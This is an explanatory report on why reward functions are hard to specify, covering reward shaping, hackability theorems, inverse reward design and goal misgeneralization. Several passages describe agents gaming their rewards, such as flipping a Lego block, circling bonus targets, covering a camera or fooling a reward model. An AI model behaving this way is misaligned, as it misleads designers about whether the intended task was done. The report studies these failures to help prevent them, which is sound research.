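# Why reward functions are hard to specify in complex environments, and how rewards for progress lead to unintended behaviour

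## What a reward function does

A reward function is the rule that gives a learning agent a number at each moment for what it does or brings about. It is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. Researchers have used the method on board games, video games, robots, and the language models behind chat assistants. Unlike in most other machine learning, nobody gives the program the correct action to copy. A person who cannot write down how to do a task can therefore still train a program to do it, if they can write down how to grade it. Writing down how to grade it is also hard, for reasons that appear even in a very small case.

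### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a robot has to cross a room to a door. The agent is the control program, which learns and chooses the robot's actions. The environment is the world that responds to those actions. It includes the floor, the furniture, the door and, by convention, the robot's own wheels and motors, because the program can send them commands but cannot change how they work. At each time step, the program receives the current state (here, the robot's position) and chooses an action, such as a step forward or to the left. Its rule for choosing is its policy. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function produces a number, the reward. Suppose the designer sets the reward to 10 when the robot reaches the door and 0 at every other step. An episode is one attempt, from the starting point until the robot reaches the door or runs out of time.

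Training does not aim at the largest next reward. It aims at the largest return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many methods count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor: a number between 0 and 1, written γ, that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 and a robot that reaches the door on its third step, the rewards are 0, 0 and 10, and

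G = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

A detour that reaches the door on the fifth step earns 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, so the shorter route is better. With γ = 1, both routes earn exactly 10. The reward function is unchanged, but the task no longer favours the shorter route, even if the designer cares about speed. The discount factor is therefore part of specifying what the designer wants, although designers often treat it as a technical setting.

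A reward function ranks every possible policy by its expected return, and the policy with the highest expected return is optimal. The return is "expected" because the same policy can produce different episodes, for example when a robot's wheels slip. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the importance of ranking all policies with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is just "reach the goal as quickly as possible", the description doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves its starting square. Both fail, but any designer would prefer one failure to the other. The order among imperfect policies matters in practice because an agent in the middle of training has only imperfect policies to choose from, and in a large environment it may never find the best one.

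### One number, two jobs

Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that designers normally use one reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide its behaviour through the learning algorithm. Abel and colleagues likewise distinguish between using reward to define a task and using it as "bread crumbs" that lead a learner to a solution.

A reward that defines a task well can still be poor at guiding a learner. Sorg gives the example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win as often as possible. A reward for winning and a penalty for losing define that task about as well as anything could, but they give the program little guidance. It makes dozens of moves and gets a single number at the end, from which the learning algorithm has to work out which moves deserved credit. The robot has the same problem if the room is large and it starts by moving at random. It may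 wander for a very long time before it touches the door, and until then every reward is 0 and all policies look equally good.

The designer is therefore tempted to add rewards for progress. In chess, the designer could also reward the program for capturing the opponent's queen, which happens earlier and more often than winning. Capturing the queen is a sensible subgoal, but the designer wants the program to win, and it might now find ways to take the queen and lose the game. The learning algorithm receives only one number per step, so it cannot separate the part that defines the goal from the part meant only as guidance. Much of the difficulty of reward design comes from combining the two. A change that makes the reward a better guide can also change how it ranks policies, and the reward then defines a different task.

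Sorg proposes separating the designer reward, which evaluates the agent, from the agent reward, which trains it. The designer then looks for the agent reward that leads to the behaviour scoring highest on the designer reward. He argues that this helps when the agent is bounded, meaning that limits on its planning, memory or model of the world keep it from maximising the designer reward directly. An agent without such limits would not need hints in its reward, so which hints are useful depends on the agent, even when the task is the same. In one of his examples, an agent keeps making poor decisions in situations it models badly. A penalty for entering those situations can improve its results, even though the designer has no objection to the situations themselves.

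There is a lot of room for this kind of help because many reward functions can fit the same task. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that countless reward functions yield the same optimal behaviour, and that the choice among them strongly affects how fast an agent learns it. For the robot, either a reward of 10 at the door or a penalty of 1 for each step that does not reach it makes the shortest route the best one. But countless other reward functions look equally sensible and do not make the shortest route the best one.

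### What the designer wants and what the agent is paid for

The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the reward used in training, which stands in for that objective. In some games the two nearly coincide, because the rules supply a score or a winner. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that other tasks do not come with a reward function, and the objective is available only indirectly, through the intentions of the person who wants the task done. People are not always clear about their own intentions. Sorg imagines a designer who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing, and who realises only when the car drives on the shoulder that this is unacceptable.

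An outcome reward is given only for the final result, such as the 10 points for reaching the door. Researchers also call it a sparse reward because most steps earn nothing. A progress reward is given along the way for apparent steps toward the goal, such as 1 point whenever the robot gets nearer to the door. It is also called a dense or intermediate reward. Reward shaping means adding progress rewards to an existing reward to speed up learning.

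Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is getting a high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended objective. Shaping is one common source of it. In the racing game CoastRunners, for example, the boat circled through the same bonus targets and did not finish the race. But a reward for the result can also be wrong. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. That face is high when the block is stacked correctly, but also when the block lies upside down on the table, and the agent learned to flip the red block over. They suggest that a fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line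 up with the top of the blue block. A person picturing a stacked block takes such conditions for granted.

Whether such behaviour counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the experiment. Krakovna and colleagues note that for someone comparing learning algorithms on video games, an agent that finds a loophole is a good result, because it has found a new way to get the score the experimenter set. The same kind of behaviour is a problem for someone who wants the agent to stack blocks.

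### Why a better optimiser does not cure a wrong reward

One class of faults comes from crude algorithms and will go away as the algorithms improve, but faults like the flipped block may not. A robot that bumps into chairs because it steers badly will bump into fewer of them after better training, as long as collisions reduce its reward. Leike and colleagues write that higher performance could bring behaviour closer to the user's intentions, because a more competent agent is better at avoiding unsafe states.

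The hope fails when the reward function ranks behaviours wrongly. A learning algorithm only searches for policies with a higher expected return, so a better algorithm gets closer to the top of the ranking it was given. In the Lego task, if the two blocks are equally tall, the red block's bottom face ends up about one block's height above the table whether the arm stacks the block or flips it. Flipping is easier and quicker, so it earns more when the discount factor is below 1. A perfect optimiser would therefore flip the block every time, even though it could stack it.

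A better algorithm can make a slightly wrong specification more harmful. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, where a poorer algorithm would have missed it and settled on something closer to what the designer meant. They conclude that correct specification can become more important as algorithms improve. The same inventiveness is welcome when the reward is right. Their example is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Unlike the flipped block, it served the designers' goal, because they wanted the program to win and Go has a clear winner.

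### A correct reward and a wrong lesson

An agent can also behave wrongly even when its reward function is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) study agents that receive correct feedback throughout training but still learn to pursue an unintended goal. In one case, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, earning a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each wrong sphere. During training, a second, scripted character visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced it with a character that took a wrong order. The agent followed that one too, moving skilfully around obstacles but repeatedly incurring penalties, even though it could observe its own past rewards. It scored lower than it would have by standing still.

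Visiting the spheres in the right order and following the other character had earned the same return throughout training, so the rewards gave the agent no basis for learning one rather than the other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a similar case from a video game, in which the agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which correlated strongly with collecting the coin in training but not afterwards.

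From the outside, a wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal can look much alike. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues an agent earned reward for chopping trees, in a world where trees grew back faster the more of them were left standing. As soon as it became good at chopping, it stripped most of its environments bare, and a long stretch of almost no reward followed. An observer might well blame the designer for paying by the tree. Yet the policy with the highest return under that very reward is to spare trees when they are scarce, and after much more training the agent learned to do so. The way to tell the two faults apart, then, is to ask what an optimal policy would do under the reward as written. If it would do what the designer wanted, the reward is not to blame. (In a large environment nobody can compute the optimal policy, so the test is clean in principle and often a matter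 of judgement in practice.)

The return also helps tell the two failures apart. The agent that flips the Lego block gets a high return, so a designer who watches only the reward will think the agent has succeeded. The agent that follows the wrong guide gets a very low return, which anyone still measuring the reward would notice at once.

The two failures therefore need different remedies. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Monsters were nearly always present in the 25-step training episodes, so the agent learned to gather protective shields. In longer episodes, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed this with no change to the reward. More varied training would do little for the Lego task, because flipping the block scores well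 on any table. Making the agent more skilled may not help in either case if nothing else changes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that if an agent plans using a learned reward model with a systematic bias, better predictions of what its actions will do could make it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

The line between the two faults depends on what counts as the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment in the task specification, so by their definition the 25-step episodes were a specification error. If the specification is only the reward function, then reward hacking can arise only from a reward that ranks behaviours wrongly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that both faults can occur together, when a designer specifies the goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly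 from it.

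## Writing down everything that matters

Two extra conditions would have fixed the Lego reward because the scene contained little besides an arm and two blocks. Most tasks involve more than that. Suppose the robot that crossed an empty room now has to carry parcels around a furnished house. Its designer still wants it to reach the door, but also cares about the vase on the side table, the sleeping dog, the wet paint in the hall, the electricity bill and many other things that nobody would think to mention. The old reward function ignores all of them, which did no harm in the empty room because none of them existed there.

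The designer can add items to the reward, but the list gets harder to finish as the environment grows. The designer knows that some items matter but leaves them out because they are hard to measure, and misses others because they arise only in conditions the designer never imagined. Even for items on the list, the reward can be only as accurate as the sensors that detect them.

### What the list leaves out

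*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of what happens when an objective omits some of what a person cares about. The person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. The attributes draw on limited resources, so once these run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Formally, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum. The person can act only through a robot, which receives a proxy objective that depends on only J < L of the attributes. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing about how the robot searches.

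If the process settles anywhere, it settles with every unmentioned attribute at its minimum. Suppose one of these attributes were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute, and score higher on the proxy, so the process would not have settled. The robot lowers the unmentioned attributes because they use resources that could raise its score elsewhere, even though the reward does not penalise them.

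Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the minimum may be tolerable, but their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. The person's willingness to trade one attribute for another must have limits, so that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. This is usually because of diminishing returns, where each further gain in one attribute is worth less while the sacrifice of another hurts more. At least one unmentioned attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Then, whichever incomplete set of attributes the proxy contains, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low.

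Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall utility is the sum of the four. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Overall utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. Using any other pair as the proxy also left the designers worse off in the end. A designer who checked the system only in its first weeks would have seen an improvement.

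A simpler example, invented for this report, shows how the loss grows with the number of things that matter. Suppose n things matter, 10 units of resource are available, and each thing is worth the square root of its share. The best plan is an even split, worth √(10n). If the reward covers only three of the things, the agent splits the 10 units evenly among those three and gets √30, or about 5.48.

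With n = 5, that is 5.48 of a possible 7.07, or 77%. With n = 20, it is 5.48 of 14.14, or 39%. The agent behaves identically in both worlds and earns the same proxy reward, so the training record would not reveal the difference. To get back to 77% in the larger world, the designer would have to list twelve things instead of three. And if the resources started out evenly spread, the agent in the larger world destroys more than half of the value it found. (Nothing here can be worth less than zero, so the calculation shows a large loss but not the unlimited one in the theorem.)

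The theorem depends heavily on the assumptions that everything competes for the same resources and that the robot never stops. A robot carrying a parcel does not control all the resources in the house, and it will leave much of what its designer forgot to mention intact because those things are not in its way. The model fits better when an agent allocates a shared budget, such as users' attention, for years.

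One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. But the robot has to know which attributes these are, and the set is presumably large and unknown. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by penalising changes to the overall state of the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

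The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. By itself this guarantees nothing, since a robot might destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy before the person could react. In the worst case, the person does best to switch it off immediately. So the model adds the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it wastes nothing and lowers an unmentioned attribute only in the service of the proxy. The person then chooses the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, defined as

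(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on attribute i. Close enough to the current state, any gain on this proxy is a gain in utility. After the robot has moved a little, the person recalculates and replaces the list. In the square-root example, a thing with share x has sensitivity 1/(2√x), so a designer with room for three items would name the three most neglected things, wait, and then name the next three.

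Combining the two remedies gives the best result. If the robot may change only the most and the least sensitive attributes, holds the rest constant, and receives a new pair at each interval, the process converges on the best possible state. This result requires the assumptions behind both remedies, and the robot must also work slowly enough for the person to keep up and must not interfere with the updates. More importantly, the person in this model observes the whole state and knows how much each attribute matters, so the only difficulty is that the robot cannot receive the full list at once. The model therefore fits a designer who leaves out well-being because it is hard to measure, but not one who has never thought of it.

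### Conditions that nobody foresaw

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who is building a robot to travel across country to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a system to recognise those terrains and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. After deployment, the robot comes to a field of lava. The recogniser has no category for lava, so it returns a meaningless label, which produces an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive straight in.

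Alice would have penalised lava if she had thought of it. More testing at home would not have reminded her, because where there is no lava, a reward with a lava penalty produces exactly the same behaviour as a reward without one. A larger environment makes this problem worse because it contains more kinds of things that were absent where the designer tested the reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants and not as a definition of it. Their assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. In symbols, the probability that a designer with true reward r* writes the proxy r̃ is

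P(r̃ | r*, training environment) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the expected true return of the behaviour that r̃ produces in the training environment, and β is how competent the method assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the reward that Alice wrote.

Suppose three candidates for the true reward differ only in giving −10, 0 or +10 for stepping on lava. All three explain Alice's written reward equally well, because her training environment contained no lava, so they stay as likely as they were before. But a candidate that rewards the robot for driving over grass becomes improbable, because Alice's written reward would have been a poor choice if she had wanted that. The robot ends up fairly sure about grass and rightly unsure about lava.

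A robot that is unsure whether the reward for lava is −10, 0 or +10 may still enter it. The average of the three is 0, so one that maximised the average reward would treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of possible true rewards and had the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across that sample.

They tested this in a small grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of each test map. They counted how often the robot entered a lava square. A robot that took the written reward literally went through the lava when it lay on the short route, while the inverse reward design robot avoided it. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The literal robot could head for the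 lava, while the inverse reward design robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target.

In a harder version, no feature represented lava. Each terrain produced its own pattern of 50 numbers, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided the lava when the reward was fitted directly to those numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known categories, because it could label lava as the target and so discard the evidence that lava was new before the planner could use it.

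The method has drawbacks that grow with the environment. A robot that avoids whatever it cannot evaluate also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give as an example. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer follow-up questions. In a large and varied environment, something is nearly always unfamiliar, so the robot might do very little or ask a great many questions. The inference also requires solving a planning problem many times, which is feasible on a grid but a bottleneck elsewhere. Finally, the robot can infer the true reward only if it is among the candidates. The original work considered only weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) kept the written reward as a weighted sum but let the true reward take any form for which the Bayesian calculation is feasible.

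### A reward that depends on sensors

So far the reward has depended directly on the state of the world. In practice a program has to calculate it from sensor readings, which may be the same in a good state and a bad one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an office cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess. The robot could earn this reward by closing its eyes instead of cleaning the office.

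Here the designer's list is complete. The designer wants a clean office, and the reward was meant to measure that. But if the reward depends only on the camera image, all states with the same image earn the same reward. The camera shows no mess when the office is clean, but also when the lens is covered, the camera faces the wall, the room is dark or the rubbish is piled behind the sofa. Cleaning takes the most work of these, just as stacking was the harder way to earn the Lego reward. A penalty for covering the lens removes only one of the alternatives. An office with more rooms, furniture and cupboards has more states that produce the same image.

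If the designer changes what the reward measures, the robot can exploit the new measure too. A robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up can create messes to clean. The designer might instead reward the robot for using bleach, since it normally uses bleach in proportion to how much it cleans. But a robot trying to maximise that reward could pour bleach down the sink, and its bleach use would no longer indicate how much it had cleaned.

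In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) recall an experiment in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object in a way that fooled the reward model. They also observe that a reward function could in principle prohibit all such tricks, provided that the state includes their effects. For the cleaning robot, the reward would have to depend on whether the lens is covered and what lies behind the sofa. Somebody would then have to measure those things reliably, preferably with sensors that the robot cannot reach.

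*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. All three examples show why a more complex environment would have this effect. It has more things for a reward function to omit, more conditions for the agent to encounter for the first time, and more ways for a bad state to look like a good one.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

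A designer might accept that the reward will be incomplete and ask for something more modest: a proxy on which any improvement leaves the true return at least as high as before. Skalse and colleagues made this precise. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

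J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and the true reward are unhackable if moving to a policy that ranks higher under the proxy never means moving to one that ranks lower under the true reward. This definition does not depend on how the agent learns.

The main example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Its return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? |
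|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone |

Roughly, a simplification is safe here if all the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail that the proxy includes. This condition is hard to meet in large environments because small omissions add up. A designer can reasonably ignore one concern that matters a tenth as much as the main one, but thirty such concerns together matter three times as much as the main one.

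Even the safe cases in the table are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also act at random, as most learning agents do at least during training. In the first row, a robot that cleans the attic with probability ½ and never cleans anything else has an expected return of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The proxy ranks the first robot higher even though its true return is lower, so the pair is hackable.

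The theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. It holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions, for any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means that from some policy in the set, one can adjust the action probabilities slightly in every direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same return. This rules out useful proxies that are simpler than the true reward but never misleading.

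The proof rests on the fact that return is a weighted sum. For each state and action, count how often a policy is expected to take that action in that state, giving later occasions less weight according to the discount factor. Call these visit counts F(s, a). Then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

with the sum running over all states and actions. Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function picks out the direction in that space in which return rises fastest. If two reward functions pick out different directions, there is always some third direction in which one return rises while the other falls. A set of policies with volume has room for a small step that way, and the policies at the two ends of the step are the pair that the definition asks for. Only when the directions coincide is there no such step, and then the two rankings are identical.

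*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same theorem by comparing the gradients of the two returns at each policy, and extends it to errors in the model of the environment that an agent plans with. If that model is slightly wrong, it can reverse the order of two policies even when the reward function is perfect. A designer who tests a complete list in a simulator can therefore still be misled.

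Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if we consider only good policies, on the assumption that a competent agent will not end up with a bad one. The policies within any fixed margin of the best still form a set with volume, and so do policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic.

If the agent is restricted to a finite set of policies, any true reward has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the small correction that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. If the true reward is changed gradually until it reverses the order of two policies, the two must be tied just before the reversal. The reward at that point can serve as the proxy, because it treats the two policies as equal without reversing any pair. With infinitely many policies packed together, there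 is no such point, because the slightest change already reverses some pair.

This exception has limited practical use. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, but even a grid with 20 squares and four moves per square has 4²⁰ of them, about a trillion. The theorem also guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the construction starts from the true reward, which the designer could not write down. It is more practical to choose among a few controllers that people have already inspected, or to stop optimising before the agent strays far from familiar behaviour. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the policies or the optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation to protect against wrong objectives.

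### How far hackability predicts hacking

Taken literally, the theorem implies that almost every reward function in use is hackable. It also seems to imply, as Skalse and colleagues point out, that nobody can safely specify a narrow task, such as washing dishes, without specifying human values in general. If the true reward expresses everything a person values and the proxy expresses only the narrow task, the two do not rank all policies alike, so the pair is hackable.

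That conclusion is too strong, for a reason that Skalse and colleagues themselves give. The definition is symmetric, so a policy that is bad at washing dishes but wonderful for the world counts as evidence of hackability, as does one that is good at washing dishes but terrible for the world. But an agent learning to wash dishes will not find a solution to climate change, so ranking that solution too low does no harm. A proxy is dangerous if training is likely to lead from an acceptable policy to a harmful one with a higher proxy return. The theorem does not show how likely this is, because it makes no assumption about the path that training takes.

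It also does not account for the size of the reversal. A proxy that ranks two nearly identical policies in the wrong order is hackable in the same sense as one that rewards driving into lava. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes small and rare reversals as unlikely to raise serious safety concerns in practice.

Other researchers have therefore used a looser test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that starts from a reference policy, such as the one already in use, on which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. In the first row of the table, a reference robot that cleans each room with probability ½ has an average true return of 1.5. The best policy under the proxy cleans the attic and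 bedroom, for a true return of at least 2, so the proxy passes this test, even though it fails the stricter one once the robot can act at random. In the square-root example with 20 things, the true return falls from 14.14 to 5.48 when an agent starts from an even split and optimises for only three of them, so that proxy fails.

The looser definition is closer to what a designer wants to know, but harder to apply in advance. It requires knowing the optimal policy under the proxy, which nobody can compute in a large environment, and that policy's true return, which can't be calculated without some way to measure the intended objective.

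Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care, though they also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which it appeared in five of nine settings. They describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". But the theorem does mean that a designer cannot conclude from the form of an incomplete reward function alone that optimising it is safe, even if the function looks sensible. The evidence has to come from the policies that training produces, so Skalse and colleagues advise validating a policy before deploying it.

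### Tasks that no reward of this kind can express

Sometimes no correct reward function exists for the designer to find. Abel and colleagues studied rewards that depend only on the current state and action, which are standard in reinforcement learning. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole episodes, and for each kind they found some tasks that no such reward can express.

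A robot passes two junctions and presses a red or a blue button at each. The designer wants it to press the same colour both times but does not mind which. If red–red and blue–blue both earn the maximum reward, then red and blue must each be a best choice at both junctions. Red followed by blue therefore also earns the maximum, whatever rewards the designer chooses. To penalise a mismatch, the designer has to change the state so that it records which button the robot pressed first.

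The limit extends beyond contrived examples. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when such rewards can express tasks with several objectives, tasks in which the designer cares about risk as well as the average result, and tasks that concern what could happen as well as what does. Abel and colleagues show that, in the finite environments they study, an efficient procedure can determine whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if it does. However, the procedure needs a complete statement of the task, so it does not help a designer who has yet to finish listing what matters.

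### Rare states with high costs

A designer who cannot finish the list can have people or automated tests examine the agent's behaviour and add whatever they find missing. How well this works depends on whether the tests reach the states that matter. If a harmful situation arises in one episode out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of missing it. Over a million episodes of use, it will arise about 100 times. If the harm occurs only under one combination of 20 yes-or-no conditions, testers have more than a million combinations to search.

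Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives a formal version of this difficulty. The paper treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives until their estimates of each objective are within a tolerance ε of each other with high probability. In the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of

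M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of parties quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. The formula supports that only if the number of values is itself enormous, since a cost that grows in proportion to the list is one that a designer can often pay.

The result on rare states concerns agents that learn about a task by sampling from it. Nayebi constructs two agents whose initial beliefs differ by a very small amount, ν, and shows that a broad class of sampling methods needs at least on the order of 1/ν samples before the exchange can begin. If ν shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, the required number of samples grows exponentially. Nayebi takes this to show that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large task spaces.

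The proof only gives the number of samples needed for agreement in a case designed to be as hard as possible, and it does not include an agent that maximises a faulty proxy. A real environment usually has structure that makes sampling easier. For example, a robot that has broken one vase does not need to break every other vase to learn that they are fragile. Still, the proof shows that no amount of computing power can guarantee that sampling a large environment evenly will cover it.

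Optimisation can make matters better or worse than the sampling argument suggests, because a trained agent does not visit states at random. If a rare state has a high proxy reward, training will lead the agent towards it, so a loophole that testers would hardly ever find by chance may become the agent's normal behaviour. That is bad for the task, but anyone who watches the trained agent can see the fault. A harmful state that earns no extra proxy reward stays rare and hidden, like the lava, until the agent happens to reach it.

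Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the parts of the task where errors would do the most harm, and using adversarial tests to look for failures there. For the household robot, this would mean staging many encounters with children, stairs and hot stoves, and relatively few with empty corridors. This is sensible, but somebody must still decide in advance which situations are dangerous, and nobody would have thought to include lava. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that most experienced developers now expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, and recommends not trusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

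## Choosing between reward for the result and reward for progress

A designer may find a sound reward for the result and still be unable to train an agent with it. If the agent never succeeds, like the robot that wanders a large room without touching the door, every attempt earns the same reward and the learning algorithm can't tell which attempts were better. The longer the agent would take to succeed by luck, the more the designer needs rewards for progress.

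### How long luck takes

Suppose a task requires n correct choices in a row, each between two options, and the agent earns a reward only if all n are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. For n = 10, that is once in 1,024 attempts, which a fast simulator can run easily. For n = 30, it is once in about 1.07 billion. Adding options to each choice also makes success rarer, so 15 choices among four options are as hard to get right at random as 30 choices between two.

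Suppose the designer adds a reward for each correct choice, and a wrong choice ends the attempt. When the agent guesses wrong, it can tell from the missing reward that the other option was right, so each failed attempt teaches it one correct choice. It fails at most n times, and n/2 times on average, because half its guesses are right. For n = 30, it needs about 16 attempts instead of a billion. A real learning algorithm needs many repetitions to learn each choice, but the number of attempts still grows in proportion to n rather than exponentially.

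This comparison makes progress rewards look better than they are, because it assumes the designer knows the correct choice at every step. Usually the designer has only a rough measure of progress, such as the distance to the goal.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a task similar to the one above. The agent flips one bit at a time in a string of n bits and receives −1 on every step until the string matches a target. Standard algorithms fail beyond about 40 bits because they only ever receive −1. A reward equal to minus the number of wrong bits solves the problem, but the paper warns that such a reward may be hard to apply to more complicated tasks. It proposes keeping the outcome reward and replaying failed attempts as if the string each one ended with had been the target. At least half of the replayed attempts then contain a reward other than −1. This method suits tasks in which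 any end state could have been the goal, such as moving a robot arm to a given position, but it is less clear how to apply it to a lost game of chess.

### A car that has to back away from its goal

In the mountain car problem, getting closer to the goal can be a misleading sign of progress. A car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. Sutton explains in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the car must first move away from the goal, backing up the opposite slope to gain momentum from the descent. The reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top.

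Rewarding the car for getting closer to the goal, the obvious measure of progress, would penalise the backward run that every solution requires. The car might learn to press uselessly against the near slope. The designer could instead reward the car's mechanical energy, a combination of height and speed that rises with every well-timed swing in either direction. But to think of this, the designer must already understand how to solve the task.

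Sutton's learner succeeded without a reward for progress. It initially estimated the future reward of every action as 0. Because each step gave a reward of -1, any action it had tried soon had a lower estimate than one it had not. Always choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore took it into new parts of the valley, and it made no random moves in the run that Sutton plots. This works well when the state is just a position and a speed, but in a large environment the agent can keep finding new things to try for a very long time without getting near the goal.

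### Bonuses for exploring

Designers can also reward exploration by adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They don't need to know the route to the goal to do this, but the bonus still gives the agent a second objective. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) measured how such bonuses change behaviour in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the agent earns a reward only if it succeeds, and a larger one if it succeeds faster. An agent could usually learn most of their maps without a bonus, which gave them a baseline.

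They tested three bonuses. A counting bonus equals 1/√N, where N is how often the agent has already seen the current state. A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for observations it predicted badly, and an entropy bonus rewards it for keeping its choices varied. They also tested each bonus with a correction that in theory stops it from changing the best policy. With the baseline, this made seven versions, and they trained each ten times on each of five maps.

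The bonuses helped where the agent had to perform several steps in order. On a map where it needed a key to open a door, the baseline failed in two of ten runs, and the counting bonus led to the earliest success. On a larger version of that map, only agents with the counting bonus learned the task. They learned it in four of ten runs without the correction and in six of ten with it.

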